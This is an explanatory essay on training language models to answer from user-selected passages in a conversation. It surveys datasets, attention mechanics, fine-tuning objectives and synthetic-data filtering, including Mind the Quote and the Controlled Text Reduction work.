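# Training language models to answer only from selected passages and to ignore the rest of the context

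## What it means to answer only from selected passages

A chat assistant built on a large language model normally answers from the conversation so far, any document the user has pasted in, and whatever the model learned in training. Sometimes a user wants it to use only part of this. For example, a user in a long chat might highlight one paragraph of an earlier reply and ask for an answer based on that paragraph alone, such as what it implies. Or the user might highlight the paragraph and ask for a summary of everything else. Researchers train models to handle such requests by giving them many examples of marked text, each with a request and the right answer.

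Commercial products already let people select passages. In *What's New in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Patton (2026) describes how a user can highlight part of a Copilot reply and press "Ask Copilot", or highlight part of an open email in Outlook so that the chat draws only on that part. ChatGPT has a similar button, but it takes one selection at a time. On OpenAI's forum, data_engineer asked for about three in *More 'Ask ChatGPT' tooltips for broswer-based chatgpt to improve UX*. These buttons only show the model what the user marked, and it can still answer from the paragraph above the highlighted words.

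### The formal definition

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Quote*, a paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, define the problem in terms of tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and they are often smaller than words: in the example from MIT's *Transformers* (2024), "talked" may split into "talk" and "ed". The conversation history is a sequence of tokens $H = (t_1, \ldots, t_n)$. The selection is a set of start and end positions in that sequence:

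$$\mathcal{R} = \{(s_1, e_1), \ldots, (s_m, e_m)\}$$

Each of the $m$ pairs picks out one selected passage by the positions of its first and last tokens. The request $U$ is the user's sentence saying what to do with the selection. Given all three, the model generates the answer $y$ by maximising

$$P_\theta(y \mid H, \mathcal{R}, U)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Since a language model writes one token at a time, this probability is a product with one factor for each token of the answer, $P_\theta(y_k \mid H, \mathcal{R}, U, y_{<k})$, where $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer already written.

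$U$ alone determines whether the model should use the marked text or leave it out. For example, "summarise this" and "summarise the rest" can come with the same $\mathcal{R}$ but require summaries of different text.

$H$ also stays whole, so the model can still read the unselected context, meaning everything else in the conversation or document. The selected words sometimes depend on that context, as they do in two of the five tasks that Zhang and colleagues define, and deleting it would then not work. Deletion would probably work for a self-contained question about a self-contained paragraph.

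### The five tasks

The paper has one base task and four extensions. These examples come from its data, with the paper's own task names in brackets.

- One passage (Base). A chat about the social contract covers Hobbes, then an imaginary country called Altruria that introduces a universal basic income, then critics who worry about individual autonomy. The user marks the Altruria passage and asks what it suggests about the social contract. The right answer is that the state provides financial stability to reduce unrest and build trust. Hobbes and the critics stay out of it.
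- Several passages (Multi-Span). A reply describes how the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan manage inflation. The user marks the passages on the Federal Reserve and the Bank of Japan and asks for the main strategies. The answer covers those two banks only.
- Exclusion (Exclude). A reply raises three concerns about AI in healthcare: diagnostic errors, patient privacy and the need for human oversight. The user marks the privacy passage and asks for a list of the main concerns, ignoring the selection. The list has two entries.
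- Combination (Info-Combine). A chat gives minimum sentences for drug possession in three jurisdictions: five years in A, three in B, seven in C. The user marks the sentence about A and asks which jurisdictions are stricter or more lenient. The selection fixes the point of comparison, and the other two figures have to come from unselected text.
- Resolving a selected pronoun (Coref, short for coreference). A news report on the world economy in 1998 warns of continued negative growth in Japan "if it didn't adopt good economic policies". The user marks "it" and asks what the pronoun refers to. The answer is Japan's economy.

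The pronoun task is the clearest example of why positions should be recorded as well as words. The same report uses "it" again a few sentences later to refer to China. If the chat program only pasted a copy of the selected word into the request, the model couldn't tell which "it" was selected. The recorded position, token 386, identifies the right one.

Zhang and colleagues call the five tasks "a minimal yet complete basis" for the ways people quote in conversation, which seems generous. The tasks overlap, since one of the paper's combination examples marks two separate passages, the prices of two laboratory instruments. And a fairly ordinary request, "use this paragraph but ignore that one", fits none of the five definitions. $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of positions that doesn't label each passage's role, so the user would have to state the roles in the request. Still, the five tasks cover many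 cases and separate some demands that are easy to confuse.

### Keeping to the text, keeping to the selection, ignoring the selection

In much work on "grounded" answers, the model must keep to the supplied text. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) has 860 public and 859 private test prompts for long answers about a document. One of its instructions reads "External sources and prior knowledge must not be used." *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which includes an updated version of the test, keeps the same prompts. The model may use any sentence in the document, but not its own knowledge. Google's research tool Gemini Notebook has a similar restriction. According to Google's *Use chat in Gemini Notebook*, chat answers use only data from the user's sources, and the user can choose which sources count, but this selects whole sources rather than passages within them.

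*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a supplied text, has a usable test of whether a question can be answered from selected passages alone. A question is grounded if the passage contains all the information needed to verify the answer. A question that asks which new fact would weaken the passage's argument fails this test, because the answer has to come from outside the passage.

Keeping to the marked part of the text is a stricter requirement than keeping to the text as a whole. In the Altruria example, an answer about Hobbes would be fully grounded in the conversation and still wrong. Slobodkin, Roit and colleagues (2022) measured the difference in *Controlled Text Reduction*. They trained a model to turn the highlighted parts of a news article into a short coherent text, then checked each fact in its output by hand. About 85% of the facts were somewhere in the article, but only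 52% were in the highlights. The check covered just ten documents and the model is old by now, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. They do show that a model can keep mostly to the article while often including facts from outside the highlights.

Even here, "only" must allow some use of unselected text. Slobodkin and colleagues allow as much of the surrounding document as the output needs to be coherent, and they found that 74% of their document-summary pairs needed some context to connect the highlights properly. "Only" can sensibly be read to mean that the model may use unselected text to understand the selection but may not add that text's content to the answer. In combination tasks, the model may also add unselected content because the user has asked for it.

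A user may instead mark a passage for the model to ignore. Ignoring paragraph two is logically the same as answering only from the other paragraphs. In practice, however, any method that simply makes marked text more prominent pushes the model toward using the passage it should ignore.

The word "ignore" is also ambiguous. It might mean that the marked content doesn't appear in the answer, or that the answer is the one the model would have given if it had never read that content. One of the task descriptions in *Mind the Quote* requires both: the ignored content "should not influence or appear in the summary". To hide a phone number, it is enough to keep it out of the answer. That isn't enough for a hiring decision, because a bare "yes" doesn't show whether the marked content influenced it. The natural comparison there is a blinded baseline, the model's answer when the marked content is missing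 from its input. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, made this comparison with two models on yes-or-no decisions about people. Telling the models to ignore race and gender reduced some of the bias between groups, but on average it moved the answers further from the blinded ones.

### Ways to fail

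In the central bank example, with the Federal Reserve and the Bank of Japan selected, an answer can go wrong by using unselected context, such as the European Central Bank's asset purchases. It can also use knowledge from training, such as the Federal Reserve's 2% inflation target, which is real but appears nowhere in the chat. It can omit selected content by describing only the Federal Reserve. In exclusion tasks, an answer can also use text marked for exclusion, as when the list of healthcare concerns includes data breaches even though they were excluded. Leakage is the general term for influence from text that the model was told not to use, so it covers both unselected context and excluded passages.

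Some of these failures are easier to detect than others. The multiple-choice version of the Altruria question has one answer based on the Hobbes passage and another based on the critics, so a model that draws on the wrong part of the chat will tend to pick one of them. A model's use of knowledge from training is harder to detect, because that knowledge often agrees with the passage. Invented material makes it easier to detect, because a model is unlikely to have learned the reasons for Altruria's basic income anywhere else.

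A test that only counts forbidden material would reward saying very little, since a model that repeats one selected sentence and then stops has leaked nothing. Slobodkin and colleagues therefore ask for all of the highlighted content and only that content. Their model covered about 46% of the highlighted facts and also added content that wasn't highlighted.

### How a model reads the conversation

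Some methods indicate the selected passages by changing the text the model receives, either repeating the selected words or putting markers around them. Others leave the text unchanged and adjust attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. This account follows *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

A model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer. In an attention step it computes three further vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, it compares that token's query with the key of every token $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the resulting scores into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions:

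$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}(\text{score}_{ij}), \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from getting too large. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights sum to one. With two tokens scoring 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. If the lower score rises to 2, the weights become equal. A model runs many of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own way of computing queries, keys and values.

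A method can change the scores, so that selected tokens weigh more or less, or change the values, so that selected tokens contribute something different. QuAda, the small trainable add-on that Zhang and colleagues propose, does both. But because no finite score gives a weight of exactly zero, lowering the score of an excluded passage shrinks its direct contribution without removing it.

A more serious problem is that these models read left to right, so a token's vector can draw only on what came before it. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired," "it" refers to the chicken. If the last word were "wide", "it" would refer to the road, but the model computes its vector for "it" before reading that word.

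The same problem applies to a request at the end of a chat. When the user asks the model to ignore the second paragraph, the model has already computed the vectors for the third, and these may contain information from the second. Blocking attention to the second paragraph from then on would leave that information in place. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) reports a very similar effect when a later sentence corrects an earlier statement. The old value kept influencing later predictions in eight of nine models, and in most of them the influence came through positions after the original statement.

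### What supervised fine-tuning does

Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a great deal of general text and trains it further on pairs, each made of an instruction and the answer it should get. The model assigns a probability to each token of the reference answer, given everything before that token, and training adjusts the weights to make those probabilities higher. In the notation above, it minimises

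$$-\sum_k \log P_\theta(y_k \mid H, \mathcal{R}, U, y_{<k})$$

which would reach zero only if the model gave every token of the reference answer a probability of one.

In the records that Zhang and colleagues print, the instruction contains the chat and the request, the output contains the reference answer, and two more fields hold token positions. For the Altruria question, the selected passage runs from token 139 to token 208, and the request, including the answer options, runs from 321 to 535. Without the passage's positions, the record would be a poor training example, because "What does this passage suggest about the social contract?" could refer to any of three passages, each with its own right answer. The model therefore needs to be given the selection, whether as a copy of the passage placed before the request, as special tokens around the passage, or as positions supplied to a modified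 attention calculation.

The fine-tuning objective rewards a model only for matching the reference answer, regardless of where the answer came from. If the model can produce the right answer from the whole chat or from its earlier training, that training pair does little to teach it to use the selected passages. Whether fine-tuning teaches a model to answer only from the selection therefore depends largely on whether the training pairs rule out those shortcuts.

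## Training data made by working back from summaries to their sources

One way to get training pairs that depend on the selection is to start from answers people have already written. Slobodkin and colleagues did this in 2022 for Controlled Text Reduction, the task of turning the highlighted parts of an article into a short text. The highlights are the selected passages and can be as short as a clause or a name. The request never varies, so the task corresponds to answering from several passages and does not cover exclusion.

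Slobodkin and colleagues built training pairs by starting from existing summaries. News collections already contain thousands of articles with summaries, and each fact in a summary should come from particular phrases in the article. An annotator finds and marks those phrases. The marked article then becomes the model's input, and the existing summary becomes the right answer. This is faster than having someone read a document, choose phrases and write a text that joins them.

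### One sentence, worked backwards

One article in the data is about companies that fly customers to the Super Bowl under a new tax law. According to one sentence in its summary, airfare and lodging are still 100% deductible, and meals 80%, if business is discussed.

The annotator takes one fact at a time. For the fact about travel, the annotator marks the phrase "Air fare and lodging are still 100% deductible" and the condition after it, a planned business meeting. The article adds that the meeting must be "in addition to the game", but the annotator leaves those words unmarked because the summary sentence omits that detail. For the fact about meals, the annotator marks "Meals are now 80% deductible as long as business is discussed." The annotator doesn't mark the next sentence, on how the old law treated meals, because the summary sentence doesn't cover it.

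Under the guidelines, annotators must mark the smallest set of phrases that fully describes the fact. If they could remove a content word without losing any detail, they have marked too much. Sometimes the best phrase is incomplete. For example, the best match for the fact that the Booker Prize was first awarded in 1969 is "The prize was first awarded in 1969", so the annotator must also mark a place where the prize's name appears in the article.

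Working backwards causes a problem when the summary contains a detail that the article doesn't. Annotators leave the detail unmatched, but it stays in the summary, so the answer treated as correct includes a fact that no highlighted passage supports. Slobodkin and colleagues call these cases rare. In the test data, one summary of an article about a solar eclipse gives a date that doesn't appear in the article.

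### Highlights by hand and by machine

The hand-made part has 488 document-summary pairs, drawn from 229 news articles in two collections from the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC). Slobodkin and colleagues use it only for development and testing. Fifteen crowd workers began the training and 11 completed it. Workers spent about ten minutes on each pair and earned $2 for it. The whole dataset cost roughly $1,400, or a little under $3 a pair.

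To measure agreement, the researchers had all 11 workers annotate the same three pairs. For each summary sentence, they divided the number of content words that both of two workers had marked by the number that either had marked:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one worker marks ten words and another marks the same ten plus two more, the score is 10/12, or about 83%. The average was 82.09, and agreement between the workers and two of the researchers was 78.23. Three pairs is a small sample, but the main causes of disagreement were harmless. For instance, the tax article mentions the need to discuss business more than once, and one annotator marked a mention that another skipped.

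A few hundred pairs provide little training data, so Slobodkin and colleagues used a program called SuperPAL to make the training set. SuperPAL splits an article and its summary into short statements and estimates the probability that a statement from one matches a statement from the other. They kept article phrases with a probability of at least 0.5. They ran SuperPAL on 1,911 further DUC pairs and on 285,073 pairs from CNN-DM, a collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories whose summaries are lists of bullet points.

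These automatic highlights are noticeably worse than the human ones. On the 488 hand-annotated pairs, humans had also highlighted 66.17% of the words SuperPAL highlighted (precision), and SuperPAL found 68.35% of the words humans had highlighted (recall). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 65.24. An IoU of 82 between two workers corresponds to an F1 of about 90, although the averages aren't calculated in quite the same way.

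The model learns from errors in the highlights. When SuperPAL misses the phrase behind a fact, the summary still contains that fact, so the training pair trains the model to add content that isn't highlighted. When SuperPAL highlights a phrase that the summary doesn't use, the pair trains the model to leave out highlighted content.

### How far the highlights steer the model

The hand check of ten documents also covered a second model, which Slobodkin and colleagues had trained on articles without the markers that show where each highlight begins and ends. Of the facts in its output, 29.94% were highlighted, against 52.48% for the model trained with the markers, and it covered 27.33% of the highlighted facts, against 45.68%. Faithfulness to the whole article differed much less, at 80.89% without the markers and 85.11% with them.

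The highlights clearly help, but even for the model that didn't receive them, about 30% of the facts in its output were highlighted ones. This is probably because it had learned to summarise news, and the highlights mark what a summariser thought worth including. A model can therefore include some of the highlighted facts just by predicting what is important.

A separate test helps to rule out guessing. Many DUC articles have more than one human summary, and each summary traces back to its own set of highlights. The researchers took the model trained with highlights and gave it the same article with the highlights from a different summary. Only the highlights changed, so any change in the output had to come from them.

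They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share. After the swap, the output's overlap with the highlighted text was 67.17, close to the 70.15 with the usual highlights. Its overlap with the original summary dropped from 59.48 to 46.86, barely above the 45.94 scored by a model that never saw highlights. This is fairly strong evidence that the model follows the highlights, but it doesn't show that the model uses only the highlighted text, since the output can follow new highlights and still add other material, as the hand check found.

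### Rewriting the summaries to fit the highlights

A year later, in *Don’t Add, don’t Miss*, the same research group (Slobodkin, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) blamed the weak results partly on the mismatch between automatic highlights and summaries. They changed the training data, added a reward during training, and changed how the model selects words.

To build the training data, the researchers kept SuperPAL's highlights and replaced the summaries. GPT-4 received each article with its highlights and wrote a new text to fit them. The prompt contained two worked examples that listed the highlights, combined them sentence by sentence and then gave the final text. GPT-4 occasionally missed a highlight while listing them, so the researchers supplied the list for each new article.

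To check the new pairs, they took ten of GPT-4's texts and marked the source phrases behind each by hand. The highlights GPT-4 had been given matched these hand-made ones with a ROUGE-L score of 79%. (ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps.) Highlights found the old way, by running SuperPAL on the same ten texts, scored 67.9%. At least in this small sample, generating texts from highlights gave cleaner pairs than searching for the highlights afterward.

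The added training stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs. The model writes many texts, a program sorts them into eight quality levels, and the model learns to produce each level when given that level's label. Afterwards it always receives the top label. The score alternates between the share of the output that matches the highlights, which discourages additions, and the share of the highlights that the output matches, which discourages omissions. On the development data, alternating gave a ROUGE-L of 70.4, compared with 67.3 for a single combined score.

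The third change applies when the model writes its answer. Before settling on a token, the program looks ahead to how the text might end if it chose that token, and compares the completed text with the highlights. For a partial output $y_{\le t}$, the score is

$$f(y_{\le t}) = \log P(y_{\le t} \mid x) + \lambda \max_{L_l(y_{\le t})} g(y_{\le t+l}, x_h)$$

where $x$ is the input, $x_h$ is the highlights joined together, $L_l(y_{\le t})$ is the set of continuations $l$ tokens long, $g$ is the ROUGE-L overlap with the highlights, and $\lambda$ sets how much that overlap counts. The method is slow, because the model has to draft a full ending for every candidate token at every step.

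The table gives the results from *Don't Add, don't Miss*. Precision is the share of facts in the output that were highlighted, and coverage is the share of highlighted facts that appeared in the output. Flan-T5 is an open language model from Google, and the LED model is a larger version of the one used in 2022.

| Model and training data | ROUGE-L against the highlights | Precision (%) | Coverage (%) |
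|---|---|---|---|
| LED, original summaries | 54.4 | 65.8 | 72.9 |
| Flan-T5, original summaries | 63.4 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| Flan-T5, GPT-4's texts | 79.9 | 79.1 | 90.8 |
| The same, with the reward | 82.1 | 81.3 | 93.4 |
| The same, with look-ahead | 86.4 | 85.6 | 91.3 |
| The same, with both | 84.6 | 83.4 | 92.3 |

The best ROUGE-L score is 32 points above the LED baseline. I'm wary of relying on that number alone, because the reward and the look-ahead both optimise ROUGE-L overlap with the highlights, the same measure used for evaluation.

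A model could get a perfect score by copying the highlights word for word, but the result would read badly. The hand-checked columns are more trustworthy, even though they cover only ten documents. In those columns, the new training texts account for most of the gain in coverage (74.0 to 90.8), while look-ahead mainly improved precision, from 79.1 to 85.6. These figures can't be compared directly with the 2022 ones, because the 2022 baseline similar to the LED row, which scored 52.48 and 45.68, was a smaller model judged on a different set of ten documents.

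At 85.6% precision, about one fact in seven still comes from outside the highlights. The paper calls the resulting model reliable for later use, which seems optimistic for users who ask for "only" the selection.

### Reviews and groups of articles

Two papers from 2024 trace each summary back to several source documents rather than one. One of them, *Multi-Review Fusion-in-Context* (Slobodkin, Shapira and colleagues, 2024), uses sets of eight reviews of a hotel or other business. Eight trained annotators produced 1,000 pairs by hand, 643 of them for training.

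Working back from a summary to its sources is harder with reviews than with news. A summary might mention "great food" where a review praises the sushi, or report that guests mostly liked the service when one reviewer loved it and another called the staff unprofessional. Annotators have to mark both the specific examples behind a general claim and the opinions that contradict it. Agreement between annotators was 61.8 for reviews, compared with 82.09 for news on the same measure. Much of the disagreement came from annotators choosing different, equally good examples.

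The researchers also used the annotations to train a model that judges whether a text contains a given highlight, so that they could measure coverage automatically. For negative examples, they deleted the summary sentence matched to that highlight, and for positive examples they deleted some other sentence. If they had left the positive examples intact, the model might have learned only to detect that a sentence was missing.

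On these automatic measures, a Flan-T5 model trained with highlights scored 72.8 for faithfulness to them and 86.4 for coverage. Without highlights it scored 53.7 and 76.9. Guessing which passages were highlighted therefore works better with reviews than with news, presumably because reviews of one hotel repeat each other. GPT-4, given one example, scored 81.6 and 85.6. A version that saw only the highlights was even more faithful, but its texts were the least coherent.

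Reinforcement learning had helped on news, but here it lowered faithfulness from 72.8 to 54.0, about the level of the model that was not given highlights, even though the reward used the same measures as the test. The paper does not explain this. It does suggest that the gains from a reward in *Don't Add, don't Miss* may not carry over to other kinds of text.

Ernst, Shapira and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Summary-Source Alignments*, applied the method to groups of news articles that share one summary. Annotators made 2,256 matches by hand across 100 groups, and SuperPAL made 1.5 million more for training and about 186,000 for development. The same matches yield data for six tasks, including finding the evidence for a given statement and writing a passage from highlights. On the task of writing from highlights, a trained model scored 40.54 on ROUGE-1, against 40.01 for GPT-3.5 with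 one example. ROUGE-1 compares the output with the human summary and penalises good paraphrases, so it is a weak measure of how well either model kept to the highlights.

The newest general model scored in these papers is GPT-4, so the results probably understate what models can do in late 2026. Recent work has mostly moved to related problems. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) addresses models adding information that their input doesn't support. *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning* (2025) includes a prompt telling the model to extract key sentences from a meeting transcript and then summarise only those, so the model makes the selection itself.

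### Whose selection it is

The highlights in all of these datasets come from summaries. Slobodkin and colleagues acknowledge that this limits them to generally important information, whereas a real user may highlight anything. Someone reading the tax article might care only about the brewery whose advisers warned its executives, which the summary doesn't mention. Training on these pairs gives a model little practice with such selections, and a test built from them can't measure how well the model would handle one. Designers of synthetic dialogues, by contrast, can put the selection anywhere.

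*SUMMHELPER* (Slobodkin, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence from people who chose their own highlights. In this tool, a user highlights parts of an article, a Controlled Text Reduction model writes the summary, and the user edits it. The tool can also suggest sentences to highlight. Six people each used it to summarise two news articles. They rated the model 4.7 out of 5 for covering their highlights and 4.2 for keeping to them.

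Six other people compared the tool with editing an ordinary automatic summary. They strongly preferred the tool for controlling what went into the summary, although it took them an average of 11.1 minutes, compared with 7.0 for editing. They often accepted only part of a suggested sentence, which is the kind of fine selection the training data was meant to support. But the ratings are subjective, and nobody counted facts. The participants were also playing intern journalists summarising the news, so they probably highlighted roughly what a professional summariser would choose.

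Amar, Shapira and colleagues (2025) built a large synthetic dataset to train a model that selects passages according to a written instruction. Using these passages as highlights, in place of the summariser's choices, might get around the limit. A person or a model would then have to write the matching text, much as GPT-4 did for the news articles.

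## Training data generated and checked by language models

In the news datasets, whoever wrote the summary had already decided what was worth selecting. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by having language models write almost everything: the conversation, the passages a user might mark, the request and the right answers. This lets them create examples in which the same request has different right answers depending on what the user selected, which news articles rarely provide. Language models also do most of the checking, which is the weaker part of the method.

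### From a topic to a marked conversation

The pipeline has five stages. First, a model samples a set of attributes for the conversation. The 102 topics are all academic subjects, such as labour law, botany or operating systems, with 67 for training and 35 for the benchmark. A conversation has one to ten turns and two to ten "information points", the separate facts that a user might want to mark. The other attributes are the tone, the length of the marked text (a word, a sentence or a paragraph) and what the user wants done with it. A model also wrote the lists of possible requests. The single-passage list includes rewriting a passage, extracting a definition and checking whether a claim contradicts the passage.

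In the second stage, a model writes the conversation and lists every passage in it that a user could quote, with token positions. Zhang and colleagues used four OpenAI models (o1, o1-mini, o3-mini and GPT-4o) and Alibaba's Qwen-plus. The text for the pronoun items comes instead from CoNLL-2012, an existing collection annotated with what each pronoun refers to.

In the third stage, a model writes one request that makes sense for several different selections, chooses those selections and writes the right answer for each. According to the paper, single-passage items have one selected passage, while exclusion, combination and multi-passage items have at least two. However, an exclusion item and a combination item printed in the paper each have only one.

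The fourth stage runs automatic checks and discards items that fail. In the fifth stage, which applies only to the benchmark, a model rates the items and people inspect those with low ratings.

The pipeline produced 23,000 training items (4,400 to 4,800 for each of the five tasks) and 5,000 benchmark items (1,000 for each task). Half of each set is multiple-choice, and the other half asks for a written answer.

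Zhang and colleagues say that separating the topics of the training and benchmark sets guarantees that models learn to quote instead of memorising content. This claim seems too strong. The split keeps the benchmark's subjects out of training, but the same group of models wrote both sets, apparently from the same task lists and with the same answer formats. Any pattern in those models' writing, such as a typical way of wording wrong options, will be in both sets, and a trained model could use it to score higher on the benchmark without answering real users any better.

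### One request with several right answers

The third stage matters in the social contract chat because "this passage" in the request could mean the reply on Hobbes, the one on Altruria or the one on the critics. The multiple-choice version offers a summary of each reply, plus a fourth option that the selection doesn't answer the question. The user has selected the Altruria reply, so the right option is A, on financial stability and trust. It would be B, on people giving up some freedom in return for security, if the user had selected the reply on Hobbes, and C if they had selected the one on the critics.

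The wrong options are therefore accurate statements about the conversation, and each would be right for a different selection. A model can't rule them out as false or off-topic, so it has to identify which reply the user selected.

A short calculation shows what this does to training. Suppose a chat and a request fit $m$ selections, all equally likely, and each has its own right answer. A model that ignores the selection has to give those answers the same probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_m$ every time, and the probabilities can't add up to more than one. Its average loss is then

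$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} \log p_r \;\geq\; \log m$$

and the best it can do is give each answer a probability of $1/m$. With three selections, its loss can't go below $\log 3$, or about 1.10, and it will be right a third of the time. A model that reads the selection can get the loss down to zero. If the question has the same right answer for every selection, $m$ is 1 and $\log m$ is 0, so training gives the model no reason to read the selection at all.

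This works as long as the chat and the request don't reveal which passage is selected, even if the same conversation appears in training fewer than three times. If the selection were the Altruria reply 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, the lowest loss a model could reach without reading the selection would fall from 1.10 to about 0.39, and a model that always guessed Altruria would be right nine times out of ten. The news highlights had a similar problem.

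*Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) points out that when a model writes questions about a document, it also decides which passages the training covers, and a few prominent ones can dominate. Listing every quotable passage before writing the request should help, though a model still decides what counts as quotable. The selections in the finished benchmark seem hard to guess. An untrained Qwen2.5-3B model that wasn't told which passage was selected got 28.4% of the single-passage questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

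### Choosing the sentences first

Another way to tie a question to particular text is to pick the text first and write the question from it. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (Radevski, Gashteovski et al., 2025) uses this method, which it calls SynQA, to train small models for a different task, finding the sentences that support a given answer. SynQA replaces the more straightforward approach of asking a model which sentences support existing questions and answers.

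A program follows links between Wikipedia articles and takes one sentence from each. In the paper's example, the sentences say that Michael Jordan won six championships with the Chicago Bulls, that the Bulls play their home games at the United Center, and that the United Center is an indoor arena in Chicago. Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, writes a question and answer from these sentences alone. Here the question is which arena Jordan won the championships in, and the answer is the United Center. For each source article, the program then adds up to three similar articles as distractors. The small model gets all the articles, the question and the answer, and learns to pick out the original sentences.

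The illustration is wrong. The sentences identify where the Bulls play, but this doesn't establish where Jordan won his six titles, because the team moved to the United Center only in 1994, after the first three. Writing a question from chosen sentences makes it likely that they support the answer, but that still needs checking. The distractors need checking too, since Radevski and colleagues assume, without testing, that they rarely contain the answer.

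SynQA also uses this order for only part of its data. For conversational questions, it uses a method fairly close to the one it was meant to improve on: the model gets a whole article, writes five to ten questions with answers, and identifies the supporting sentences itself.

Still, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, trained on about a million SynQA samples, scored an F1 of 78.2 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one article. The same model reached at most 56.1 when trained on data made in the usual order, and the 70-billion-parameter model, without this extra training, scored 52.5. On CoQA, one of the other test sets, the larger model scored 79.8 and the SynQA model 74.8. In a trial with 12 people, highlights from the SynQA model cut the average time needed to check an answer from 172 seconds to 149, with about the same accuracy.

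It's hard to say how much of the gain comes from choosing the sentences first, because the comparison data also used different source texts and took its labels from a vote among several models, apparently all much smaller than the one that wrote SynQA's questions.

A designer could adapt SynQA's samples to train a model to answer from a selection by marking the sentences, asking the question and using the answer as the training target. But the question about Jordan has the same answer whichever sentences are marked, so $m$ is 1 in the calculation above, and the model could learn to ignore the marks. To prevent that, the samples would need questions whose answers depend on which sentences are marked, like the one in the Altruria chat.

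### The automatic checks

In their fourth stage, Zhang and colleagues turn each item into a multiple-choice question whose options are the answers for the different selections. The generating model then answers the question with part of the text missing. An item must pass every check that applies to it.

| Check | Text the model receives | The item passes if the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Only the selected passages (in combination tasks, also the related context) | picks the right option |
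| Necessity | The text without the selected passages | picks a wrong option, or can't narrow the options to one |
| Context (combination tasks only) | The selected passages without the related context | picks a decoy answer written to ignore that context |

The Altruria item should pass both checks that apply to it. Given only the Altruria reply, the model should pick option A, which matches the reply's explanation that a basic income was meant to reduce unrest and build trust. Nothing in the reply supports B or C. With that reply removed, the replies about Hobbes and the critics remain. B and C each match one of them, while A describes a country that the chat no longer mentions, so the model has no good reason to pick A.

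A list of prices for laboratory instruments shows what the context check is for. The user selects two of them, at $500 and $300, and asks which instruments cost more. One option, apparently the decoy, says that none do. That is a natural conclusion for a model that has only the two selected prices, and if the model picks it, the item really does depend on the surrounding text. (Exclusion items need the first two checks the other way round, since their answers come from the unmarked text.)

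These checks are sensible, but fairly easy to pass by luck. Suppose an item is so badly written that no option is supported, and the model guesses among the four. It passes the sufficiency check a quarter of the time, by picking the option marked correct, and the necessity check three quarters of the time, by picking any other. If the model answers once per check, about 19% of such items pass both. Requiring it to pick the marked option four times out of four in the sufficiency check would bring this below 0.4%.

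A more recent pipeline uses scores instead of a single pick. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, generate questions about long documents, each with at least seven criteria for a good answer. A model answers once with the document and once from memory, and a second model works out what share of the criteria each answer meets. Calling these shares $p_+$ and $p_-$, the question is accepted only if

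$$p_+ \geq 0.60, \qquad p_- \leq 0.30, \qquad p_+ - p_- \geq 0.40$$

The first condition is a sufficiency check and the other two are necessity checks. An answer that met six of ten criteria with the document and three of ten without it would satisfy the first two conditions and fail the third. The necessity checks remove the whole document, so they catch questions that a model can answer from memory but not questions that it can answer from a different paragraph. The same thresholds would also work with single passages removed.

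On the first attempt, 32.5% of the generated questions failed. To test whether filtering mattered, Wu and colleagues trained one model on 3,000 samples that had passed and another on 3,000 unfiltered samples. The model trained on filtered samples solved 19.17% of the tasks in CL-bench, a test of learning from long documents, and the other solved 17.75%. The difference is about 27 of 1,899 tasks. Each model was trained only once, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The case for this kind of filtering seems strong in principle, but the evidence that it improves the trained model is weak.

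Filters can also be too strict. The sufficiency check removes correct items that are too hard for the generating model. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) describes this problem in programming data, where the verifier's ability limits the quality of a synthetic training set. It recommends varied, difficult problems and filters that are neither too lenient nor too strict.

### What invented facts add

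Altruria doesn't exist, so a model can't rely on what it learned about the country in training, which makes the results of the checks easier to interpret. Suppose the user had selected the reply on Hobbes instead, so that B was the right option. Because the model learned about Hobbes in training, it might pick B in the sufficiency check even if the reply were garbled. It might also pick B in the necessity check, with the reply missing, because B is the standard account of the social contract. The item would then fail, even though a user could reasonably ask it.

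This could skew the training data. If items about familiar facts fail more often, the selected passage in the remaining conversations will tend to be the invented one. A model could then do well by picking whichever option mentions something unfamiliar. The paper gives no rejection rates, so it's unclear whether the skew is large enough to matter.

Invented facts are useful in the unselected context too. In a chat about operating systems, the user selects an explanation of "page stealing", a way of reclaiming memory, and asks for a more readable version. An unselected reply describes an invented system called ZyloSys. If details of ZyloSys appeared in the rewritten passage, they could only have come from the unselected text, whereas the model might have remembered details of a real system.

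However, the pipeline doesn't include invention among the attributes it samples, and much of the printed data is about real things such as serotonin or the Federal Reserve. Wu and colleagues alter facts more systematically, by having a model rewrite real documents, including court opinions and technical standards. The model renames the people and organisations, changes the numbers and reorders the lists. In one test, a model answered every question about a well-known technical standard correctly without seeing the document, but it scored almost zero after the rewrite.

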